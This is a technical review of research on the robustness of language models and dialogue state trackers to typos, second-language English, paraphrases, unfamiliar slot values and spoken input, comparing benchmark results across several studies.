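Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates slips at a keyboard in 12 languages. It first multiplies the number of words by a chosen typo rate. "I would like to leave Friday from Cambridge" has eight words, so a rate of 10% gives one typo, 40% gives three and 70% gives six. MulTypo then picks a word w with probability

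P(w) = √|w| / Σ √|v|,

where |w| is the number of letters in the word and the sum covers every word v in the sentence. "Cambridge" has nine letters, so its square root is 3. The square roots of all eight word lengths add up to 16.3, so the program picks "Cambridge" with a probability of 18% and "to" with a probability of 9%.

MulTypo is more likely to put a typo towards the middle or end of a word than at the start. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, leaves one out or swaps two adjacent letters. It swaps letters only if different hands normally type them. It could write "Cambirdge", because the left hand types "r" and the right hand types "i", but not "Cambrigde", because the left hand types both "d" and "g". It doesn't alter numbers, so a typo can't change the answer to a maths problem.

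Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge whether sentences seemed natural, using 15 from MulTypo and 15 from a program that didn't account for keyboard layout. In English, people found an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the other program's. MulTypo also did better in ten other languages, but not in Arabic.

They then tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks covered logical inference, multiple-choice questions, school maths problems and translation, and none was conversational. The typos appeared only in the questions, not in the instructions.

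**Model size.** With typos in 10% of words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score on clean text and the largest lost 3.7%. OLMo shows a similar trend, but in the Qwen family the middle model lost the most, at 8.2%, while the smallest and largest both lost 5.7%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models are somewhat more robust. However, both Gemma models lost about 2.3 points, and the percentages differ because the clean scores do. The smallest fell from about 23.8 to 21.5 and the largest from about 61.4 to 59.1. The largest model is clearly better on misspelt text, mainly because it is better on text of any kind.

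Half of the models had been instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions. This raised their scores but didn't make them more robust, and they often lost at least as many points on misspelt text as the untuned models. On school maths problems, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to 33 when 40% of the words had typos. Adding examples to the prompt also tended to raise the Gemma and Qwen scores without narrowing the gap between clean and misspelt text.

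The losses also varied by language. At a typo rate of 10%, Gemma lost 11.9% of its score in Russian and Qwen lost 17.5% in Bengali. Qwen lost a smaller share in Arabic, French, German and Russian than in English, although Zhao and colleagues describe English as consistently among the most robust languages.

The way a program makes typos can matter more than how many it makes. Zhao and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model maths problems with a typo rate of 70%. It scored 38.8 with MulTypo's errors, 16.4 with misspellings from Wikipedia and 12.0 with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. Across five tasks and three typo rates, MulTypo's errors lowered scores the least in 12 of 15 comparisons. MulTypo's rule against changing numbers may account for part of the difference in maths, and some of the Wikipedia edits replaced a word with another that had a different meaning.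 Tests with random letter errors, such as Ganesh and colleagues', may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary typing.

MulTypo simulates only physical keyboards, so it leaves out touchscreens and autocorrect, which can turn a typo into a correctly spelled wrong word. It doesn't cover Japanese either, where software converts typed sounds into characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) found that pressing a wrong key before the conversion hurt accuracy more than choosing the wrong word among those that sound alike.

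### Typos in second-language English

People who write in a second language make typos too. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the program Trans-EnV to rewrite English prompts as beginners might write them, with versions for speakers of eight languages, including Arabic, French and Mandarin. They then used MulTypo to add typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%.

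One of the six tasks, MT-Bench, is a multi-turn conversation. GPT-4o graded the replies for helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity. The last column shows how much the loss from both changes together exceeds the sum of their separate losses, averaged over languages and typo rates.

| Model | Clean English | Learner English | Typos in 70% of words | Extra loss when combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
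| ChatGPT-5.2 | 4.40 | 3.93 | 4.18 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.11 | 3.92 | 3.87 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.14 | −0.12 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 3.54 | 3.24 | 3.07 | 0.03 |

Typos alone lowered the scores of ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 5% and 6%, and those of the two smaller models by 13% to 14%. Learner English lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score twice as much as typos did, while the other three models lost more to typos. However, the test mistyped seven words in ten, which few people do. The losses generally grew with the typo rate, so at a more ordinary rate, learner English could be the larger problem for the other three models too.

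For ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, combining misspellings with learner English lowered scores more than the separate losses suggest. Correct grammar may help a model work out a misspelt word, and learner English removes some of that help. The evidence for this is weak, because the extra losses varied widely across conditions and the models' settings made their replies partly random. MT-Bench grades the general quality of a reply, so these losses aren't comparable with losses in JGA.

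Two other tasks, IFEval and AlpacaFarm, use requests to an assistant rather than longer conversations. IFEval uses a program to check whether a reply meets exact requirements, and typos in 70% of words lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score from 78.4% to 52.9%. On AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4o compares each reply with a reference answer, ChatGPT-5.2's win rate fell only from 92.2% to 91.4%. This may be because a typo in IFEval can damage the word that states a requirement, while the program still checks for the original requirement. A judge of overall quality is less likely to detect that a reply missed it.

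The remaining three tasks test knowledge, maths and common sense and aren't conversational. Typos in 10% of words lowered scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by 0.8 points for ChatGPT-5.2, 2.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's score fell by 10.5 points, but the same typos lowered it by only about one point when the questions were already in learner English, so its clean score of 69.2% may be wrong. Learner English without typos lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score by 12 to 17 points, depending on the imitated speaker's first language. Some of that drop may come from the rewriting itself, since putting a technical exam question into a beginner's English can remove information needed to answer it.

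## Is new wording or an unseen name harder for a model?

The harm that paraphrasing does to a dialogue system varies across benchmarks. RADDLE's paraphrases lowered SOLOIST's JGA by 12.9 points, and those in Amazon's seven-noise suite lowered BERT's intent accuracy on ATIS by 18.6 points. But when Li and colleagues paraphrased the MultiWOZ test set for CoCo, three state trackers lost at most 2 points of JGA. The same trackers lost up to 30.8 points when the user asked for something different, such as a restaurant or a station that wasn't in the training data. This gap may overstate how much harder new names are than new wording, because CoCo's paraphrases were mild and many of its new values were stranger than an unfamiliar name.

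### Why the paraphrase tests disagree

CoCo's paraphrases come from back-translation. A program translates the user's sentence into German and then back into English, which often changes some of the words or their order. Li and colleagues kept the K most probable German translations and the K most probable English versions of each, which gives K² candidates. They ranked these by

score = log P(German | original English) + log P(new English | German).

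The table compares this test with the three others. Losses are in points.

| Suite | Source of the paraphrases | Distance from the original | Training data | Measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo | Back-translation | Not reported | All of MultiWOZ's training set | JGA | At most 2 |
| LAUG | Language model, writing from the label | 74% of words changed | All of MultiWOZ's training set | F1 on dialogue acts | 3.3 to 4.9 |
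| RADDLE | Crowd workers | Wording of slot values changed in 20% of cases | 50 dialogues per domain | JGA | 7.4 to 12.9 |
| Seven-noise suite, ATIS | Trained annotators | Slot values unchanged | All of ATIS's training set | Intent accuracy; slot F1 | 18.6; about 3 |

The largest loss in the table is in intent accuracy, but state trackers output slot values, not intents. BERT's score on slot values fell only about 3 points on the ATIS paraphrases. The intent loss also seems specific to ATIS, because BERT's intent accuracy hardly changed when the annotators paraphrased SNIPS.

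The number of altered turns explains part of the gap between CoCo and RADDLE. CoCo alters only the latest user turn and leaves the earlier conversation as it was, so a misread paraphrase affects one turn. RADDLE's main results reflect paraphrases in nearly every turn, and the errors carry over. A loss of 2 points is about 4% of the 49.4% that TRADE, one of CoCo's trackers, scored on the original sentences. Suppose that paraphrases make a tracker misread 4% of the turns it would otherwise get right, and that a five-turn dialogue has a paraphrase in every turn. If errors are independent and permanent, the average loss is

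(1/5) × Σ (1 − 0.96^t) ≈ 11%, for t from 1 to 5.

SOLOIST lost 24% of its clean score to RADDLE's paraphrases, so accumulation could account for about half of that loss.

RADDLE's small training sets may account for some of the rest. But Liu, Wang and colleagues' slot-filling model was trained on far more data and still lost 7.7 points of F1 on paraphrases.

Li and colleagues ranked candidate translations by probability, and the most probable translation of a short request is often close to the original. They also discarded candidates that lost a slot value, kept the original sentence if no candidate passed, and didn't translate turns in which the user gave no new information. Their paraphrase test therefore contains some unchanged sentences, but they don't report how many.

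TripPy, the tracker that copies words from the conversation, provides the best check because both CoCo and CheckDST tested it after training on the full MultiWOZ data. In CoCo it lost no more than 2 points. In CheckDST, which used LAUG's paraphrases, it was right on the original but wrong on the paraphrase at 26.1% of all turns. For a net loss of only 2 points, it would also have had to change from wrong to right at about 24% of all turns, or nearly two-thirds of those it originally got wrong. This is very unlikely, so the different scoring methods can't explain the gap. Either LAUG's paraphrases were harder, or errors accumulated over several altered turns, or both. CoCo's 2-point loss is evidence of how trackers handle light back-translation, but weak evidence of how they handle unusually phrased requests.

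### Reading a name or remembering it

A paraphrase test usually keeps slot values such as names unchanged, so it can't show whether a tracker takes a name from the dialogue or has memorized it in training. The standard MultiWOZ test set has the same limitation, because nearly all of its names and places also appear in the training data.

Some names are also much more common than others. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, measured this with normalised entropy. If a slot has R possible values and value i fills it in a share rᵢ of cases, then

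H = Σ rᵢ × log_R(1/rᵢ).

H is 1 when all values are equally common and 0 when the slot always has the same value. It is 0.999 for the day of a train journey, 0.753 for the destination and 0.217 for hotel parking, where nearly everyone wants a space. Cambridge is one of 13 train destinations, but a tracker that guesses it before the user names a city will be right in about half of the train dialogues.

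In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, SimpleTOD, a tracker built on GPT-2, correctly recorded the user's day of travel as Wednesday but also recorded Cambridge as the destination, which nobody had mentioned. The names that are common in the training set are also common in the test set, so an ordinary score hides much of this guessing.

Qian and colleagues replaced the names and other values in the test set with values from Schema-Guided Dialogue, another collection of task conversations, so that "bridge guest house" became "best western of long beach". They tested one generative tracker, DST-BART, which is built on BART. Its joint goal accuracy (JGA) fell from 56.0% to 27.0%, meaning it got about half as many turns right.

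One of the published failures clearly shows memorisation. In the altered conversation, the system suggests Hotel Kings Cross, and the user accepts and then asks about Cinelux Almaden Cinema. DST-BART copied the cinema's name correctly but recorded the hotel as "a and b guest house", which appears nowhere in the conversation.

In the same example, the belief state labeled as correct includes Saint John's College as well as the cinema, but nobody in the conversation mentions the college. It is probably the attraction that the cinema replaced, left in the label by mistake. A tracker that processed the conversation perfectly would still get a JGA of 0 on this turn. Qian and colleagues don't report how many labels have this problem, so the true effect of the new names may be smaller than 29 points.

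Labels for names were inconsistent even before the replacement. When the system suggested a hotel and the user asked about it, some annotators added the hotel's name to the belief state and others didn't. Qian and colleagues made the labels consistent, changing more than 70% of the dialogues, and then retrained three trackers. JGA rose from 45.6% to 55.2% for TRADE, from 53.6% to 62.1% for SimpleTOD and from 56.0% to 67.4% for DST-BART. These gains are several times larger than the loss CoCo found with back-translation. Some apparent errors on names are therefore disagreements about when a name belongs in the belief state.

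### How CoCo changes a request

CoCo ("controllable counterfactuals") tests how a tracker handles a different but plausible user reply at the same point in a conversation. The correct belief state changes with the reply, so this is a directional test.

Its simplest version, value substitution, keeps the sentence and replaces the values in it. Li and colleagues replace a value only if it appears in the user's sentence and not in the system's last utterance. Without this rule, the user might accept a different restaurant from the one the system just recommended, which would make no sense. The rule also leaves unchanged any value that nobody states literally, such as "yes" for hotel parking.

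The full method can also change which details the user gives. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user wants a restaurant in the centre, and the system asks for any preferences. The user replies, "It needs to serve British food and I'd like a reservation for 18:00." This turn adds the cuisine and the time to the belief state.

CoCo first changes these values. It can drop a slot, change a value and add a slot, in that order. Here it drops the time, changes British to Chinese and adds a party of two. A small language model called T5 then writes new replies based on the system's question and the new values. Li and colleagues trained it on MultiWOZ conversations, so it writes much like the people in the dataset. Two filters check its candidates:

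| Candidate reply | Result |
|---|---|
| I want to book a table at a Chinese restaurant. | Rejected, because the party size is missing |
| Sure. I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 2 people at 18:00. | Rejected, because nobody asked for a time |
| Yes, I want to book a table for 2 at a Chinese restaurant. | Accepted |

One filter searches for the required values and rejects the first candidate. The other, a BERT classifier, predicts which slots a reply mentions and rejects the second. T5 tends to add a time because users in the training data often give a time and a party size together. The classifier has a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 93.5% on validation data, so some unwanted details probably get through.

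Finally, CoCo updates the belief state. It removes the British cuisine and the 18:00 booking, keeps the central area from the previous turn, and adds the Chinese cuisine and the party of two.

Li and colleagues use three lists of frequent, neutral and rare slot combinations to control which slots can appear together. In the MultiWOZ training data, when a user gives a restaurant party size, 39.2% of the accompanying slots are times and 2.1% are cuisines. The test data have almost the same proportions, so they contain few requests like one for a Chinese restaurant for eight people, even though such requests are ordinary.

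Three people with a background in language processing checked 100 original turns and 100 from each version of CoCo. They judged that the values matched the sentence in 96% to 99% of CoCo's turns, compared with 85% of the originals, so wrong labels can't explain a 30-point loss. The reviewers also rated 87% of the original sentences as human-like, compared with 90% of CoCo's sentences with frequent combinations and 82% of those with rare ones. These differences are small given that each group had only 100 sentences.

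### What the trackers lost

Li and colleagues tested SimpleTOD, TripPy and TRADE, a neural network that generates each value and can copy words from the conversation. They drew new values from two lists, an in-domain list of values that are in the MultiWOZ test set but not the training set, and an out-of-domain list of values from outside MultiWOZ. For slots with no suitable new values, such as a hotel's area, both lists reuse familiar ones.

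| Slot | In-domain list, examples | Out-of-domain list, examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cuisine | europeon, brazliian, weish | sichuan, lobster, taco |
| Train destination | cambridge, ely, leicester | fullerton, irvine, oceanside |
| Train day | monday, friday | april 11th, april 20th |
| Nights in a hotel | 1, 8 | 30, 39 |

Replacing values with ones from the in-domain list lowered joint goal accuracy (JGA) by up to 11.8 points. This drop is a poor measure of how trackers handle new names, because the list's three cuisines are all misspellings and its destinations include Cambridge, the most familiar name in the dataset.

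The out-of-domain list lowered JGA by about another 10 points for each tracker, but unseen names may not explain the whole drop. The list also gives dates for train journeys where MultiWOZ has days of the week, and it includes hotel stays of more than a month. The human checkers judged whether a sentence was fluent and fitted the conversation, so a request for 36 nights could pass.

The next table shows the effect of the full CoCo method. The first row gives scores on the original sentences, with SimpleTOD's taken from its own paper. Each of the last three rows gives scores with one of CoCo's operations left out.

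| Test, JGA | TRADE | SimpleTOD | TripPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 49.4 | 55.8 | 61.3 |
| CoCo with all operations | 26.2 | 31.6 | 42.3 |
| Without dropping slots | 25.7 | 31.1 | 42.1 |
| Without adding slots | 30.4 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| Without changing values | 34.1 | 40.9 | 48.3 |

When CoCo fails to produce a reply that passes both filters, a harder version, CoCo+, uses value substitution instead. With rare slot combinations, CoCo+ lowered TRADE's JGA from 49.4% to 18.6% and TripPy's from 61.3% to 35.5%.

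TRADE's overall score understates its drop in accuracy because CoCo doesn't change turns in which the user gives no new information. Correct answers on those turns contribute 13.8 points to TRADE's score. The contribution from all other turns fell from 35.6 points to 4.8, a loss of about 87% of the correct answers there.

*Counterfactual Matters* (Huang, 2021) reports an even larger drop, from 50.91% to 16.27%, in a similar test of trackers that generate values. Huang attributes differences between such trackers partly to model design and partly to how values are distributed across domains.

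### New values or new combinations?

New values seem to cause most of the loss in CoCo. Replacing values without changing the combination of slots lowered JGA by up to about 22 points when the new values came from the out-of-domain list. The hardest version of CoCo+ lowered it by 25.8 points for TripPy and 30.8 for TRADE. Accuracy also fell further as the slot combinations became rarer, so combinations have a separate effect.

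Leaving out only the value changes raised TRADE's score by 7.9 points, SimpleTOD's by 9.3 and TripPy's by 6.0. Leaving out only the added slots raised their scores by 4.2, 4.4 and 8.1 points, respectively. TripPy was therefore the only one of the three trackers that had more trouble with added slots than with changed values.

These numbers don't fully separate the two causes, because an added slot also gets its value from the list of new values. A sentence with an added party size may have both an unusual combination of slots and an unfamiliar value, such as a party of 37. One wrong slot fails the turn, so if a sentence has two difficult values, making only one of them easier may not raise JGA. For TRADE, the two gains add up to 12.1 points, about half of its 23.2-point loss. A test that added slots with familiar values would show the effect of rare combinations more clearly.

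Unfamiliar formats may explain much of TripPy's drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues found that in the hardest test, its accuracy fell furthest on most train slots and on the hotel booking day. The out-of-domain list replaces weekdays with dates for trains and hotels but keeps weekdays for restaurants, and Li and colleagues don't list the restaurant booking day among the slots with the largest drops.

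Retraining gave a similar result. Li and colleagues added CoCo+ conversations to TripPy's training data, using a separate list of new values with dates in March and stays of 20 to 29 nights. The test had dates in April and stays of 30 to 39 nights. TripPy's JGA on the hardest test rose from 35.5% to 56.2%. It can't have memorised the April dates, but it may have learned that a date can answer a question about the day. The added conversations also contained rare slot combinations, so the improvement doesn't come only from learning the formats of values.

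This may also help reconcile two claims about TripPy. *TripPy* (2020), which introduced the tracker, reports that it handles rare and unseen values very well, while Li and colleagues found all three trackers almost equally vulnerable to new values. TripPy can copy any string, but a date or an odd name can mislead its classifier before it copies anything, as scrambled names often did in CheckDST.

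Trackers built on BART allow a fairer comparison between wording and names. Qian and colleagues' DST-BART lost 29 points when the names changed. CheckDST's BART tracker lost at most 9.5 points to LAUG's paraphrases, which is the gap between its JGA and its cJGA. The two studies used different editions of MultiWOZ, and some of Qian and colleagues' labels were wrong, but the difference is large enough that unseen names are probably harder than new wording for trackers of this kind. For intent classification, new wording can be harder, as in ATIS, because the name of a city rarely affects whether someone is asking for a flight.

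### Do large language models have the same weaknesses?

TRADE, SimpleTOD and TripPy learned their task from MultiWOZ's training dialogues, in which most users want to go to Cambridge, so they also learned to expect that destination. A general language model that follows written instructions hasn't had this training and should be less biased toward a particular city. Its training data may still include some of the conversations, since MultiWOZ has been public since 2018.

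There is more evidence about wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions about science, common sense, reading comprehension and other subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, while the answer options stayed the same. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

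Average accuracy over all models also fell, but by less, from about 59% on the original questions to 54% on the paraphrases. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions, so the 5-point drop is approximate. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on paraphrases, one did better, and the other five scored within the typical range.

The average includes six models that scored about 24%, roughly what guessing would give with four options. Their scores on each benchmark were almost identical, so they may have chosen the same option number every time. Paraphrases would not lower the score of a model that did this, so the models that could answer the questions probably lost slightly more than the average.

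In a further experiment, each model wrote out its reasoning five times and gave its most common answer, but this didn't solve the problem. Accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, while consistency fell by about 7%. Some models couldn't follow the procedure reliably.

Memorization could also explain the lower scores on paraphrases. If a benchmark question was in a model's training data, the model may recall the answer from the exact wording, just as a tracker may recall a hotel from MultiWOZ. A paraphrase makes recall harder even if the model understands both versions equally well. In the same study, more models tended to do worse on paraphrases of older benchmarks, which fits this explanation. However, the correlation across only six benchmarks was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant.

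Newer models such as GPT-5 also fail some tasks when the instructions are reworded, but none of these results measures how well a language model handles an unseen slot value. A multiple-choice question lists the correct answer, whereas a booking assistant must copy a name exactly from the conversation. The conversations in which Qian and colleagues replaced names could test this if someone first removed the old names from the labels. A model that read the names would score about the same on the original and altered conversations, while one that relied on memory would score lower on the altered ones because it would enter hotels that nobody had mentioned.

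## Does simulated speech noise predict results on real speech?

In the LAUG study, two of the models were also tested on recordings of real speakers, and their scores fell much further than they had on simulated speech.

### LAUG's test with real speakers

Liu and colleagues took 120 combinations of one to three dialogue acts from the MultiWOZ test set. They asked people to express each combination aloud in two different ways, which produced 240 utterances. The speakers chose their own words and recorded themselves on their own computers, with whatever background noise was there. DeepSpeech2 transcribed the recordings with the same settings as in the simulated test. Software then located the slot values in the transcripts, and people checked the labels.

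The table gives F1 for models trained only on clean text.

| Model | Original test | Average of the four simulated tests | Simulated speech recognition | Real speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | 91.33 | 84.28 | 77.98 | 63.55 |
| BERT | 93.40 | 86.95 | 82.35 | 65.22 |

BERT lost an average of 6.5 points on the four simulated tests and 28.2 on the real one. Simulated speech recognition, the hardest of the four, lowered its score by only 11.1 points. The real test is imprecise because it has only 240 utterances, but chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between these two results.

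### Three explanations for the gap

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to several kinds of noise occurring in the same utterance, whereas each LAUG generator adds only one. They also sorted BERT's errors by cause:

| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording | 21 | 43.8% |
| Features of speech, such as spoken numbers | 14 | 29.2% |
| Noise | 12 | 25.0% |
| Other weaknesses of the model | 14 | 29.2% |

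The shares add up to more than 100% because 12 of the 48 errors, a quarter, had more than one cause.

Combined noise could account for the size of the loss on real speech, but only under extreme assumptions. BERT's losses on the four simulated tests add up to 25.8 points and MILU's to 28.2, close to their losses of 28.2 and 27.8 on real speech. But nearly every utterance would need to contain all four kinds of noise, and their effects would have to add up fully. This doesn't fit the error analysis, in which three-quarters of the errors had a single cause. Dong, Zhao and colleagues also found that three kinds of noise together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

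The speakers' wording is another likely cause. One speaker asked, "How much should I pay for the train ticket?" The transcript contains no obvious recognition error, yet neither BERT nor MILU found the request for a price. Asking each speaker for two versions of the same request may also have encouraged less common phrasing. LAUG's paraphrases lowered BERT's score by only 4.9 points, so they probably vary less than people's wording does.

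The recogniser may also have made more errors on home recordings than on a synthetic voice. In one case it transcribed "please" as "police", and MILU recorded "police" as a second destination. Liu and colleagues give neither a WER for the recordings nor scores on manual transcripts, so the recogniser's effect is unknown.

The error counts may cover only some of BERT's errors. If it misread only 48 of the 240 utterances, it got 80% entirely right, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 65. At least one label is also wrong. The transcript reads "The train from Cambridge arrives at seventeen o'clock", but the label gives Cambridge as the destination. BERT made the same mistake and received credit for it, but lost credit for giving the time as "seventeen" without "o'clock".

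### How much of the loss comes from the recogniser?

Manual transcripts let researchers separate recognition errors from the other differences between speech and text. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) recorded 107 conversations, about four hours in total, about hotels, restaurants and attractions in San Francisco for *How Robust R U?*. One participant played a tourist with a set of goals, and the other played an agent with access to a database. They transcribed everything by hand and ran the tourists' speech through a recogniser, which had a word error rate of 24.09%. It turned "price range" into "pressure engine" and "parking cost" into "parking coast".

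They then tested TripPy, the tracker that copies words from the conversation, after training it on written MultiWOZ dialogues. Its JGA was 54.27% on MultiWOZ and 0.43% on the spoken conversations, where it got four of 936 turns right.

JGA is so low here that it says little about the causes, but F1 over the slot values is more informative:

| Test | F1 on slot values |
|---|---|
| Written MultiWOZ | 90.8 |
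| Spoken conversations, manual transcripts | 48.6 |
| Spoken conversations, recogniser's transcripts | 43.2 |

TripPy still lost 42 of the 48 points with perfect transcripts, so most of the loss must come from differences other than recognition errors, such as conversational phrasing and the move from Cambridge to San Francisco, with its unfamiliar hotels and districts. A simulation that added only recognition errors to MultiWOZ would have missed most of the drop.

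Recognition errors hurt performance more in another task, where the system had to detect questions that its database couldn't answer, such as how much a hotel charges for parking. The F1 for detecting these questions fell from 0.92 on manual transcripts to 0.77 on the speech recogniser's transcripts.

A recogniser can also return several possible transcripts, called hypotheses, instead of only the most likely one. Kim, Liu and colleagues ran TripPy on up to ten versions of each conversation and combined the values it found. This raised its scores slightly, but not significantly. There was little to gain, because even the best of the ten hypotheses for each utterance had an average WER of 21.89%, only about two points below the recogniser's first choice. Using several hypotheses helped more with detecting questions, where one readable version could be enough.

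The recordings became part of a public competition, the tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC10). *Knowledge-grounded Task-oriented Dialogue Modeling on Spoken Conversations Track at DSTC10* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) added a test set of 783 conversations with a word error rate (WER) of 26.25%. TripPy's joint goal accuracy (JGA) was 0.39%. Eleven teams competed, and the JGA of each team's best entry ranged from 0.14% to 46.16%.

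The winning entry used the same imperfect transcripts as TripPy but scored an F1 of 91.2 on slot values, against TripPy's 41.2. The transcripts must therefore have preserved enough information to recover most of the values, so spoken input did not make TripPy's sharp drop inevitable. The winning team had prepared its models with artificial dialogues, new slot values and simulated speech errors.

### The same dialogues in synthetic and human voices

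The next challenge, DSTC11, compared synthetic and human speech more directly. In *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)*, Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022) produced three spoken versions of the user's turns in written MultiWOZ dialogues. A synthetic voice read the text in the first version, crowd workers read it aloud in the second, and crowd workers paraphrased it in the third, keeping the names and times. The system's turns remained as text.

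Soltau and colleagues had also replaced many place names, hotels and restaurants with American ones and shifted the times, so that trackers couldn't rely on memorised values. These results are for their largest tracker, which has 11 billion parameters. They trained it on written dialogues with many different slot values and tested it with two speech recognisers, their own and OpenAI's Whisper.

| Version of the user's turns | JGA, their own recogniser | JGA, Whisper |
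|---|---|---|
| Written text | 52.8 | 52.7 |
| Synthetic voice | 32.1 | 35.6 |
| People reading the text | 27.9 | 32.3 |
| People using their own words | 26.1 | 30.9 |

The synthetic voice alone lowered JGA by 17 to 21 points. Human voices lowered it by another 3 to 4, and new wording by less than 2.

Whisper's WER was only 4.6% on the synthetic voice and 8.9% on people reading the text, but a tracker depends heavily on a few words, and the words a recogniser gets wrong often include names and times. *OLISIA* (Jacqmin, Druart and colleagues, 2023), which describes the winning system, measured two simple repairs to Whisper's output. Rewriting times such as "quarter past 10 am" in MultiWOZ's format raised JGA by 1.5 to 2.1 points. Correcting names to match the system's own spelling, such as changing Whisper's "Itta Benna" to the town name "Itta Bena", added 0.3 points on the synthetic voice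 and 0.8 on people using their own words.

These human recordings were probably easier than ordinary speech. Soltau and colleagues discarded recordings that were too noisy or unintelligible, partly by checking how well a recogniser could transcribe them. They also found that people sounded stilted when reading the text, and acknowledge that self-corrections are rarer in the recordings than in natural conversation.

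New wording may have mattered less than in LAUG's real-speaker test because the workers saw the original sentence before rephrasing it. The tasks also differ, since a state tracker records booking details and has no slot to fill when a user only asks the price of a ticket. LAUG's models had to recognise that question, which BERT failed to do.

### When people actually hold the conversation

For *SpokenWOZ*, Si, Ma and colleagues (2023) had 250 people hold 5,700 conversations by phone, using MultiWOZ's database and similar tasks. They recorded 249 hours of audio and transcribed it with a commercial recogniser. Some users gave an identity number a few digits at a time over several turns, correcting themselves as they went. In one example, the user says "7 5 2 5" and then "I'm sorry, 7 5 2 4", which the recogniser transcribes as "I'm sorry, 7 5 to 4". The tracker has to replace the last four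 digits and keep the earlier ones.

The language model SPACE had reached a joint goal accuracy (JGA) of 57.5% on written MultiWOZ, but it reached 22.73% on SpokenWOZ, even though Si and colleagues trained it on SpokenWOZ conversations. Leaving out the slots whose values users spread over several turns raised its score to only 26.99%. With all slots included, the best system, which processed both the transcript and the audio, reached 25.65%.

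Longer conversations may explain part of this fall. SpokenWOZ dialogues average about 18 user turns, compared with about 7 in MultiWOZ. If errors are independent and permanent, a JGA of 57.5% over 7 turns implies that the tracker handles each turn correctly about 86% of the time. At that rate, JGA over 18 turns would be about 32%, so length could account for much of the fall even if each turn were no harder. The calculation probably exaggerates this effect, because many turns in a phone call contain only a word such as "yeah" and give the tracker nothing new to record.

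### Should a system transcribe speech first?

The trackers above mostly take transcripts as input, but newer speech language models process audio directly. *VocalBench-DF*, from October 2025, tested 22 of these models on 2,300 factual questions read aloud by a synthetic voice. Its nine kinds of disruption resemble those in LAUG and in real speech, though the questions are not booking dialogues. Six of the disruptions affect what the speaker says, and the other three add background sound.

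The scores are relative to each model's accuracy on undisturbed speech, so 1 means no loss. The table also shows GPT-4o-audio, which is one of the 22, and a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the question and GPT-4o answers it.

| Disruption | Speech models, average | GPT-4o-audio | Whisper, then GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words or sounds | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Filler words | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
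| Pauses | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Another question, then a correction | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| The question, then a digression | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| A digression, then the question | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| White noise | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Background music | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Other people talking | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

*VocalBench-DF* gives people a score of 0.97, based on raters who listened to a tenth of the recordings and judged whether they could make out the meaning. The raters didn't answer the questions, so their score shows that the recordings were intelligible, but the difference between 0.97 and 0.82 doesn't measure how much better people would have answered.

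The pipeline gave steadier results than the average speech model, but the comparison favors it because it uses GPT-4o, which is much stronger than the small language models behind most of the speech models. GPT-4o-audio is a closer match, and it falls clearly behind the pipeline only on white noise. Without white noise, it averages 0.97 and the pipeline 0.96. Kimi-Audio, an open speech model, scored 0.98 across all nine disruptions, so steady results don't require separate transcription.

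The low average for a digression before the question comes from fourteen models that scored below 0.3; the other eight scored at least 0.87. *VocalBench-DF* suggests that the weaker models focus on the false start. But the digression lasts about 45 seconds at the middle level of severity, and many of these models use Whisper's audio encoder, which takes in 30 seconds at a time. Some may never have received the question, which would also explain why they did much better when the question came first.

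Repetition lowered the scores here but not those of LAUG's models. The two results are consistent because LAUG repeats only whole words and doesn't test repeated sounds. Here, repeating whole words left the speech models' average score at 0.95, while repeating sounds anywhere in a word, as a person with a stammer might, lowered it to 0.65.

Transcribing first can help with disfluency because it gives the language model text, the kind of input it was mostly trained on. The recogniser may also leave out an "um" or a repeated word, and a strong language model can easily interpret a written phrase such as "no, wait, I mean". The benefit depends on the recogniser. When *VocalBench-DF* replaced Whisper with an older recogniser, Wav2Vec, GPT-4o's relative score at the middle level of severity fell from 0.94 to 0.57 with white noise and to 0.70 with other people talking.

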